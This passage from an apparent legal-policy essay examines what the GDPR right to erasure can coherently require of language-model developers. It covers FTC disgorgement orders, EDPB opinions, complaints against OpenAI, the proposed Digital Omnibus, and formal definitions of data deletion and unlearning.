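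The FTC's wording requires deleting a model "developed in whole or in part" with improperly obtained photos, even if nobody can extract a face from it, and even if it would have worked just as well without them. Because the requirement depends on how the model was developed, the usual tests for memorisation are irrelevant. This is reasonable for a face recognition system built largely on one app's photos, but applied literally to a language model, it would mean deleting the whole model because of one unlawful source among thousands.

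These orders also do nothing for a person who simply wants her data out. The FTC acts when a company has deceived or mistreated consumers, and the law it enforces gives individuals no right to sue. If a developer lawfully collected Mara's three pages, she could not use any of these cases to have her phone number removed. (Rite Aid is a slightly different case from the others, since the FTC objected mainly to how the company used the system.)

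### Three situations under EU law

In August 2024 the Irish data protection authority took X, formerly Twitter, to court for training its Grok models on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed that summer. The agreement did not settle what should happen to any model already trained on them, and the Irish authority put the general question to the European Data Protection Board.

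The EDPB replied that an authority can fine a developer, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any order must be proportionate, which depends on the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach, the volume of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. An authority may also consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining. It can order erasure even if no one like Mara has asked for it.

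The Board distinguishes three situations for later use of the model, depending on whether it still contains personal data and who is using it.

If a developer unlawfully trains a model that retains personal data, and then uses the model itself, an authority can order it to delete the data. The developer then can't keep processing that data in the model. Without such an order, the authority has to decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. A developer that relies on legitimate interests to run its chatbot has to weigh those interests against people's rights, and the unlawful training counts against it.

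In the second, another company uses the model. A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on someone else's model is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing, so it must check appropriately how the developer trained the model. The Board expects it to ask where the data came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The riskier the use, the more thorough the check should be. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that it complies with data protection law. An authority may consider that declaration, but it isn't conclusive. Filters that the bank can't switch off may count in its favour.

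In the third situation, a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes sure it is anonymous before anyone uses it. If the developer can demonstrate this, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training doesn't affect whether its later use is lawful. If a user then enters personal data, the GDPR applies to that data as usual.

Suppose a company trains a tumour detector on stolen hospital records, and the finished model retains nothing about any patient. The FTC's wording would require the company to delete the model, while under the Board's third situation a hospital could use it without breaching the GDPR. The Board still leaves authorities their full range of corrective measures to punish the company for the training, but erasing a model that contains nobody's data would be harder to justify as proportionate.

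This gives developers a good reason to make their models anonymous. It also lets them keep most of what they gained from breaking the law, which the FTC's orders were designed to prevent. The problem is smaller for general-purpose models, because a model trained on the open web will almost certainly fail the Board's test for anonymity.

### OpenAI in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in the West to act against ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had published more information about its training and given people a form for objecting to the use of their data and a way to request the erasure of inaccurate information. OpenAI told the Garante that correcting the inaccuracies was technically impossible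 at that point.

In December 2024, days after the Board adopted its opinion, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had told people too little about it, and had failed to report a data breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It did not order the company to delete or retrain a model, although the Board had confirmed that authorities can order this. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

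The Garante's most lasting effect was therefore on OpenAI's procedures, through the conditions it set in 2023 for letting the service return.

### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could not block certain outputs about him without also blocking other information about him. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart because OpenAI's European headquarters are in Dublin. The Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025.

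That month noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer produced the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

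Erasure fits neither case well. The murder story probably didn't appear in any document that OpenAI could have removed from its training data, so retraining without the pages about Holmen might not prevent it. The GDPR's accuracy principle suits these cases better, because it applies to whatever the company puts out about a person, wherever it came from. But the correct details about Holmen's family may well have come from training data, and they made the false story believable.

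### What developers do when somebody asks

OpenAI says in its privacy policy that, because of how its models work, it may be unable to correct every inaccuracy. People can instead ask the company to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output, so the remedy is mostly output suppression. The request form asks for the prompts that produced the information, which people have to find themselves. OpenAI weighs each request against the public's interest in having the information.

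Blocking names in a model's output can be a blunt measure. Late in 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely called him a criminal. It also stopped at "David Mayer", which OpenAI attributed to a tool that had flagged the name by mistake.

Developers offer people more control over their own chats, but only for future training. When Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations in 2025, it let users refuse. Users who agree and later change their minds can keep their chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in runs already started and models already finished.

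Meta began training AI models on European adults' public posts in May 2025 and offered them a form to object. The form covers only a person's own posts, so Meta may still use public posts in which friends mention them. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused in preliminary proceedings, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis.

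These practices resemble some of the measures that the EDPB lists as ways for a developer to help its interests outweigh those of the people whose data it uses. All of the measures go beyond what the law requires. A developer could offer an unconditional opt-out before training starts, or keep a list of people who don't want it to collect their data from particular websites. It could erase data on request even where the GDPR gives no ground for erasure. It could also let people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the output, so that its engineers can try unlearning techniques. An opt-out is by far the easiest of these because it keeps the data from reaching the model, but it doesn't help people who learn about the training only after a chatbot has revealed personal data such as their phone number.

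Companies have trouble with erasure even when no model is involved. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how controllers in many industries handle erasure requests. In a joint report published in February 2026, they identified weak internal procedures, difficulty deleting data from backups, and companies that used ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The proposal included a narrower definition of personal data, which the member states have rejected, and two rules written for AI.

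The first, Article 88c, would have stated that developers may rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to build and run AI. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that introduce an EU law, justifies this on the grounds that AI relies on data, including personal data, which "may in some instances be retained in the AI system or the AI model" (quoted in wired-gov's *EU simplification agenda*). The Commission therefore agrees with the EDPB, and not with the Hamburg authority, that a model can contain personal data.

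The second concerns sensitive data, such as information about health. The GDPR prohibits its use except in listed cases, and anyone who collects billions of web pages will collect some. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that a strict reading would make large-scale training permanently unlawful. The Commission proposed a new exception. The draft, as quoted by the European dentists' association (CED, 2026), would require developers to take measures to avoid collecting such data and to remove any they found anyway. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place, provided they protected it and kept it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

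The member states first rejected Article 88c in the Council of the EU. In April 2026 the Council's presidency, then held by Cyprus, explained why in a note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026). The presidency said that the article added nothing, because data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests. It also said that the GDPR is meant to apply to every technology alike, and that singling out one legal basis might suggest that it ranks above the others. It noted that the unconditional right to object that the Commission had included might be technically hard to put into practice.

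Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the change, but the change did not last. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council took the package off its agenda in June after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. AAVIT, which is a Czech industry association, had called for the delay along with more than 30 others. Ireland took over the presidency in July and brought the article back as Article 88bis. The Council adopted it on 21 October as part of its negotiating position.

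According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the adopted text would let developers process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Whatever legal basis they chose, they would need safeguards and would have to respect the existing right to object under Article 21.

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Any information relating to an identifiable person | Narrower | Unchanged |
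| Legitimate interests as a basis for AI | Possible, but not mentioned | Stated in a new article | Stated in a new article |
| Objecting to AI training | Only on grounds relating to the person's situation | Unconditional | As today |
| Sensitive data found in training data or a model | No special rule | Remove it, or keep it out of outputs if removal takes disproportionate effort | Delete it, or keep it out of outputs if deletion is technically impossible |

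The third row may matter most for Mara, because the right to object is her most likely route to erasure. Under Article 21 she has to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the developer can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The Commission would have let her object without giving reasons, but the member states, who otherwise defended the GDPR against the Commission, did not keep that proposal.

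### For and against the AI article

Supporters of the package want clearer rules and lower costs. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne, quoted by White, said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". A summary on the European Parliament's website, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)*, puts the savings at €5 billion or more by 2029. That estimate covers the whole package, including new rules on reporting cyberattacks, so it gives little indication of how much the AI article would save. Some businesses thought the Council had been too timid. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

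noyb (2026), in *AI*, calls the article "digital expropriation". It objects that companies could use data that people entered decades ago, including data about people who were never their customers. The supposed safeguards, it adds, would apply even if the article didn't mention them. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data. Teachers' unions raised a related worry in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), about data from pupils and staff.

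noyb reads the article as an automatic finding that a developer's interests outweigh everyone else's. Cornelißen thinks it leaves the balancing test in place, because that test is part of the legal basis to which the article refers. His reading fits the text better. If it is right, the presidency's objection from April still holds and the article changes little on paper. It might have an effect later if authorities and courts took it as a sign of how the balance should usually come out. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor also saw no need for such an article. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that they recommended in their joint opinion that legislators clarify the balancing test and the right to object if they kept the article.

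None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though noyb lists Germany among the supporters. The German objections that Rudl mentions concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training. Negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission can start only once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. In June, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026). But the camps in the Parliament were still far from agreement in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

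### Sensitive data that stays in the model

The rule on sensitive data has attracted less attention than Article 88bis but bears more directly on erasure. It would be the first GDPR provision to provide for cases where data can't be removed from a model and to specify what the developer must do instead.

The Council made the Commission's version stricter. The exception would cover only residual sensitive data that a developer picked up incidentally, so nobody could use it to collect medical records on purpose. The fallback also seems narrower, since Cornelißen describes it as letting a developer leave the data in only if deletion was technically impossible. The Commission would have allowed this if deletion took disproportionate effort.

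When the fallback applies depends on what "impossible" means. A developer can always delete a record from a dataset, and can remove it from a model by retraining from scratch, so on a literal reading the fallback would never apply to a model. If "impossible" means that no affordable method works, the fallback would apply to nearly every large model, and the Council's wording would differ little from the Commission's. ztfr.eu criticised the Commission's draft for similar vagueness, and for offering little practical guidance on erasing data once it is embedded in a trained model.

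Suppose the model has memorised a sentence in which Mara mentions taking the drug. Under the Council's text, the developer would have to delete it or, failing that, make sure the chatbot never repeats it. This rule wouldn't cover her phone number, which isn't legally sensitive data. The ordinary right to erasure would cover it, but that right has no fallback for data the developer can't remove. Read literally, the law would then require more of the developer for her phone number than for her medical history.

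## What can a right to erasure coherently require?

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but it doesn't define erasure. The right is hard to implement even in ordinary databases. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) report in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* that authorities impose a penalty over this right about once every nine days, which they take as a sign that engineers still treat it as simply deleting files.

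When a developer has trained a language model on the data, "erase me" can mean at least five things:

- *Delete my records.* Remove the pages about me from the training data and leave them out of future training runs.
- *Undo my influence.* Make the model what it would have been if I had never been in its training data.
- *Make my data unrecoverable.* Ensure that nobody can get it back out of the parameters.
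- *Stop stating it.* Keep the chatbot from giving out my data, whatever its parameters contain.
- *Stop inferring.* Keep the system from working out things about me.

Meeting one of these demands doesn't ensure the others. A developer can delete Mara's three web pages while its existing model still outputs her phone number, or retrain without any page about her and still have a chatbot that guesses her job. Bogen and colleagues point out that a request to delete training data may not concern a model's outputs at all, although researchers now pursue both goals under the name "unlearning".

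### The text of Article 17

The European Union's regulation lists six grounds for erasure. A controller must erase personal data if it no longer needs the data for its purpose, if the person withdraws her consent and no other legal basis remains, or if she objects and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds. It must also do so if it processed the data unlawfully, if another law requires erasure, or if it collected the data by offering an online service to a child. Mara would probably have to object. If an authority found that the developer had no legal basis for collecting her pages, she could instead rely on unlawful processing, under which the developer's interests would not count.

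The article also lists five exceptions. A controller may keep data to the extent that it needs the data for one of these purposes:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation or an official task
- public health
- archiving, research or statistics, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it
- legal claims.

A newspaper could rely on free expression to keep its profile of Mara online. A model developer might argue that its users have a right to information about politicians, but it would struggle to show that anyone's freedom of expression depends on the model retaining a pharmacist's phone number.

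None of the exceptions covers erasure that is merely difficult or expensive. The article mentions cost only in its second paragraph, which applies to a controller that has made the data public. Such a controller must take reasonable steps, considering the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. If a developer publishes the parameters of a model that has memorised Mara's number, the second paragraph seems to require the developer to inform the companies that downloaded them of her request.

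The deadline also leaves little time to retrain a large model and test it. According to the CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), a controller has one month to respond, and can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous.

### Deletion as leaving no trace

Cryptographers have tried to state exactly what a company owes someone who asks for deletion. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, start from the idea that deletion should leave no trace. They compare two histories. In the real one, a user gives a company some data and later has it deleted. In the imaginary one, she never contacts the company at all. An examiner looks at everything the company has stored and everything other people have received from it, and tries to tell which history took place. The company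 passes if, whatever method the examiner uses,

|P(examiner answers "real" in the real history) − P(examiner answers "real" in the imaginary one)| ≤ a negligible amount

Erasure, as Garg and colleagues define it, requires more than removing a file. If a company stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted one can reveal its size and perhaps its owner. The company must also erase whatever it derived from the data, which they acknowledge goes further than their reading of the GDPR. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, which seems to let a company keep the results of that processing. Garg and colleagues object that those results may contain the original data, for example when a model has memorised it.

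The definition also forbids the company from showing a user's data to anyone else, since nobody else would have seen it if she had never shared it. No public message board could satisfy this rule, because people post there so others can read what they write. A looser version of the definition lets a company pass data on to others who will delete it when asked.

### Deletion as control

In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) propose a definition of deletion that message boards can meet. A controller may use a person's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, what the controller stores and does must not depend on her data, except through the effect the data has already had on other people.

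Their test also imagines a history without her, but it keeps everyone else's messages exactly as they were, including messages they would never have sent without her. Let R be the random numbers the controller actually used, and R′ a substitute set. The controller passes if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

state produced by the others' messages and R′ = actual state after the deletion

and if R′ is about as likely as R, by the same inequality that defines differential privacy. There must be a believable explanation of what the controller now holds in which she played no part.

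The two definitions give different results when other people's data depends on the deleted data. Suppose Alice posts something on a message board, Bob copies it into his own post, and Alice then asks for deletion. If deletion must leave no trace, the board has already failed, because Bob has seen her post. If deletion means control, the board must delete Alice's post but can keep Bob's.

Garg and colleagues avoid some of these dependencies by assumption. In one of their examples, a website uses a secret formula to turn a user's name into a pseudonym. The user opens a second account under that pseudonym and then deletes the first. The website still holds the pseudonym and could work out her name from it. Under their definition, the website may keep the pseudonym unless she asks it to delete both accounts. Mara would similarly have to tell a developer her old usernames before it could find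 the pages that contain them.

Neither definition matches the GDPR well, because both concern data that a person handed over herself. Cohen and colleagues would treat pages that other people wrote about Mara like Bob's post, so a developer could meet their definition without removing any of those pages, even though they contain her personal data.

Control also allows a developer to do nothing in some cases. Cohen and colleagues show that a developer who trains a model with differential privacy and then deletes the training data can ignore later deletion requests. Thudi and colleagues had argued that a definition of unlearning is not well defined if it lets a developer do nothing and claim to have unlearned. Cohen and colleagues reply that if a person has almost no influence on the model, there is almost nothing to remove. This reply works for knowledge of the drug. For the job title, it depends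 on whether the privacy guarantee covers one page or everything about Mara. Cohen and colleagues add that differential privacy should not protect a company that collected data without proper consent.

### Google Spain and the partial remedy

The main precedent for a partial remedy is the CJEU's *Google Spain SL. v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014), decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Anyone who searched for Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, found an old newspaper notice announcing an auction of his property over social security debts. EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain* recounts that he unsuccessfully asked the newspaper, *La Vanguardia*, to stop showing it.

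The Court held that a search engine may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name even if the page itself is lawful, accurate and still online. Searching for a name produces a structured overview of the person, which lets anyone build a profile that would otherwise be very hard to put together. The search company's economic interest alone can't justify this intrusion. The person's rights usually also outweigh the public's interest in finding the page, unless, for example, the person has an important role in public life. People don't have to approach the publisher first, because other sites can easily copy a page and some publishers are outside EU law. Information that was once relevant can also become irrelevant or excessive with time.

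Staufer reports that Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its results, 84% of them from private individuals. Google approves between 3.4% and 34.4% of requests in categories such as professional information, but between 48.2% and 96.8% in categories such as addresses and sexual orientation. If developers judged requests the same way, Mara would have a better chance of getting her phone number erased than her job title.

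A chatbot that answers "Who is Mara Lind?" assembles much the same kind of profile, so the Court's reasoning supports an order to leave certain facts out of that answer. The order would be limited in the same way. Cohen and colleagues note that Google removes a result only from searches related to the person's name, so other searches still find the page. They also concede that no existing formal definition, including theirs, captures a remedy that works by making information harder to find.

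The comparison doesn't show that a developer may leave Mara's number in its model. The auction notice stayed online because the newspaper had its own reasons, and possibly its own legal protection, for publishing it. With a chatbot, the same company often controls both the parameters and the answers, and nobody needs the parameters to contain her number. The main reason to leave it there is that it is hard to remove, whereas a search company can delete an entry from its index.

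### Five demands, four residues

The first table shows how far each demand can succeed for the four things that training may leave of Mara.

| Demand | Phone number | Job title | Knowledge of the drug | Ability to guess her income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete my records | Possible | Possible, if someone finds all forty pages | The developer can delete her post, but the knowledge stays | Only guesses that someone has stored |
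| Undo my influence | Possible by retraining | Possible by retraining without all forty pages | Almost no influence to undo | Almost no influence to undo |
| Make my data unrecoverable | Possible by retraining, perhaps by unlearning | Harder, because many prompts can retrieve it | Nothing of hers to recover, unless her wording survives | Nothing of hers to recover |
| Stop stating it | Possible | Possible, but may block useful answers | Would block medical information | Possible if the answer names her |
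| Stop inferring | Little to infer, since digits are unpredictable | Only by a rule against guessing people's jobs | Not an inference about her | Only by a general rule |

The second compares how someone could check each remedy, what it costs and who else it affects.

| Demand | How to check it | Cost | Other people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete my records | Inspect the files, though this can't rule out a secret copy | Low once someone has found the pages | Authors of those pages, and others they mention |
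| Undo my influence | Audit the new training run | A full run, which many requests can share | People whose data becomes easier to extract |
| Make my data unrecoverable | Attack the model, which can reveal failure but not prove success | Low for unlearning, a full run for a guarantee | Users, if the model gets worse at other tasks |
| Stop stating it | Ask the chatbot many times in different ways | Low | People with the same name, and anyone with a good reason to ask |
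| Stop inferring | Test it on texts by people whose details the tester knows | Low to write a rule, high to enforce it | Users who want legitimate estimates |

### Remembering whom to forget

A filter has to store what it blocks, so Mara can't have the company both forget that she exists and make sure its chatbot never mentions her.

Garg and colleagues suggest a weaker standard under which a company may remember that it deleted something, but not what. A block list with Mara's name on it fails even this standard, unless she accepts that her name isn't part of what she wants deleted. The developer could store a scrambled version of her phone number, then scramble every number in an output and check for a match. But there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a thief who knew the method could scramble them all and find hers. Adding a secret key to the method and storing it elsewhere would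 make this much harder. The exception for legal obligations probably lets a developer keep the minimum it needs to carry out her request.

A rule that applies to everyone avoids the need for a list of people who have exercised their rights. The CNIL recommends such rules over lists, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. A chatbot that gives out no private phone numbers protects Mara without storing hers, and it also protects people who never asked. Such a rule is harder to write for job titles, because the chatbot would have to distinguish private individuals from people whose work is of public interest.

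The case for general rules is strongest for inference. Suppose Mara asks a company never to estimate her income, and somebody pastes in an unsigned letter she wrote. To refuse, the system would first have to work out that the letter is hers, which would require a profile of her writing style. A ban that covers only Mara would therefore require more surveillance of her than no ban. A rule against estimating any private person's income from their writing avoids this problem, but it would also stop Mara from using the system to find out what her own posts reveal.

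Under the CNIL's 2024 guidance, if an output about someone comes from statistical inference on what a user typed, and not from the model's memory, the user is responsible for it, not the provider. This is reasonable when the user is a bank, but if the user is a curious neighbour acting for private reasons, the GDPR may not apply to anyone.

### A fact with forty sources

For Mara's job title, a developer has to consider all forty pages at once, or she could make forty requests and achieve nothing.

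The developer might reply that the fact is already public. Cohen and colleagues discuss an earlier definition under which this excuse would work, because a controller could keep any information that other people had already seen. A message board, for example, would never have to delete a post that someone had read. They reject the definition as too permissive, and for models trained on the web it would reduce the right to almost nothing. *Google Spain* also supports rejecting it, since Costeja González could act against the search engine while the newspaper's page stayed up.

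Deleting all forty pages may still be the wrong remedy. A page might list twenty pharmacists, and a newspaper profile may contain much that isn't about Mara. The developer could instead replace her name in its own copy, which would help protect her while leaving the other people's information in the training data, though readers might still recognise her from the rest of a detailed profile. It would also have to avoid collecting the originals again before the next training run. An objection list would help, but it again means keeping a record of who people are.

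Even then, a chatbot with a search tool can find the forty pages online and repeat what they contain. The developer can prevent that only by filtering what the search tool returns, as Google did with its own results.

### When a million people leave

Suppose the random error in a model's income guesses shrinks with the square root of the number of people whose writing it learned from, as the error in an average does. If one of a million people withdraws their writing and the developer retrains the model, the error grows by about 0.00005%. If half of them do, it grows by 41%, and if all of them do, the model can't make the guess.

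A developer that considers each request separately could therefore keep the whole ability after everyone has left. Each time, it would compare the model with one trained without that person, find no difference and do nothing. To avoid this, it has to compare the model with one trained without everyone who has left so far.

Formal definitions differ on whether a model must lose its usefulness once everyone has asked for deletion. Cohen and colleagues explain that most definitions of unlearning require it to become about as useless as an untrained model. Under another definition, deletion as control, a model trained with differential privacy can stay as it is. Differential privacy still protects each person individually, but it gives a large group no meaningful protection as a group. Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable when an organisation publishes a result once and never updates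 it.

If the developer collected the data lawfully, leaving the existing model alone seems right, because Article 17 covers only data about the person who requests erasure, and a general ability isn't about any of the people who asked. Their requests would still affect the developer's next model, which couldn't be trained on their records. If the developer obtained all the data unlawfully, the case for removing the whole ability is much stronger, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that group deletion may work better in that situation.

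Mass withdrawals of data also affect the people who stay. If most of those who leave speak the same dialect, the next model will work worse for other speakers of that dialect who wanted to keep their data in. Individual requests don't reflect this effect, so it is a matter for collective decisions of the kind Viljoen proposes.

### How far the duty should go

The case for full retraining is that anything less leaves the person's data in the model while the company tells her it is gone. If the right to erasure extends to information embedded in a model, as Nolte and colleagues argue, and Article 17 has no exception for cost, then a developer that can't remove the data any other way has to retrain. This argument is strong for data the developer had no right to use, but it goes too far as a general rule. Bogen and colleagues call deleting an entire model for one person's request an extreme and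 over-broad reading of Article 17, because thousands of other people's data went into it too. Retraining also can't guarantee what the chatbot will tell people about Mara, which may be what she cares about most.

The argument for output suppression is that people are mostly harmed by what a system outputs, and *Google Spain* shows that courts accept remedies of this kind. But a filter leaves the parameters unchanged, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model's refusal to answer doesn't show that the information is gone. Suppression is therefore a good temporary remedy for her phone number but a weak permanent one. It may be the only remedy that works for false statements the model makes up.

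The CNIL takes a position in between. It expects a developer to consider retraining unless this would be disproportionate to the developer's own rights, such as the freedom to conduct a business. Whether it is disproportionate depends mainly on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its disclosure could do. If it is, the developer must use robust filters or similar measures instead. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, a newer version of the guidance, calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions" and allows complexity and cost to be taken into account. A filter might be enough until the next training run for a phone number that appears once in a thousand attempts. A sentence about Mara's health that the model gives on the first request would justify much stronger measures.

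This approach fits the evidence best, but it has two weaknesses. Article 17 provides for weighing interests when someone objects to the processing, but not when the controller processed the data unlawfully, so the legal basis for scaling the duty is uneven. The approach could also reward carelessness, because a developer that kept no record of its sources would find removal most expensive and could claim the lightest duty. An authority could ignore costs that the developer brought on itself.

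Preventive rules reduce the problem before anyone has to ask for erasure. The CNIL recommends leaving some time between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people can object while deletion is still easy. It also expects developers who scrape the web to keep the URL of each page, which makes someone's data easier to find later. Developers could also remove all private phone numbers before training. Such rules protect the many people who will never learn that their data is in a training set. They can't replace individual requests, though, because whoever writes a general rule can't know that one person needs her home address removed to hide from a violent former partner.

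### Incoherent, expensive and feasible demands

Mara can coherently demand that a model be no more likely to output her phone number than a model trained without her pages. She can't coherently demand that it be unable to output the number, because any model that can write digits gives every ten-digit number some probability, and anyone who generates enough numbers will eventually get hers. She also can't coherently ask for her share of the model's knowledge of the drug to be removed, since there is almost nothing to remove.

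Requiring a developer to retrain a model without one person's data is coherent but expensive. If a training run cost $100 million, so would honoring that single request. Sharing the run among 10,000 requests would bring this down to $10,000 each. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, leaving out the requesters' data would cost little more than finding it.

The developer can already take several useful steps. It can delete the three pages with Mara's number, keep their addresses on an exclusion list, and stop its chatbot from giving out private numbers. It can also try to make the model unlearn the number, then check whether the model still assigns it a higher probability than similar numbers. If it supplies the model to other companies, it can require them by contract to use only the latest version, as the CNIL suggests. A developer that has published the parameters for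 anyone to download can ask people to delete the old version, but cannot make them do so.
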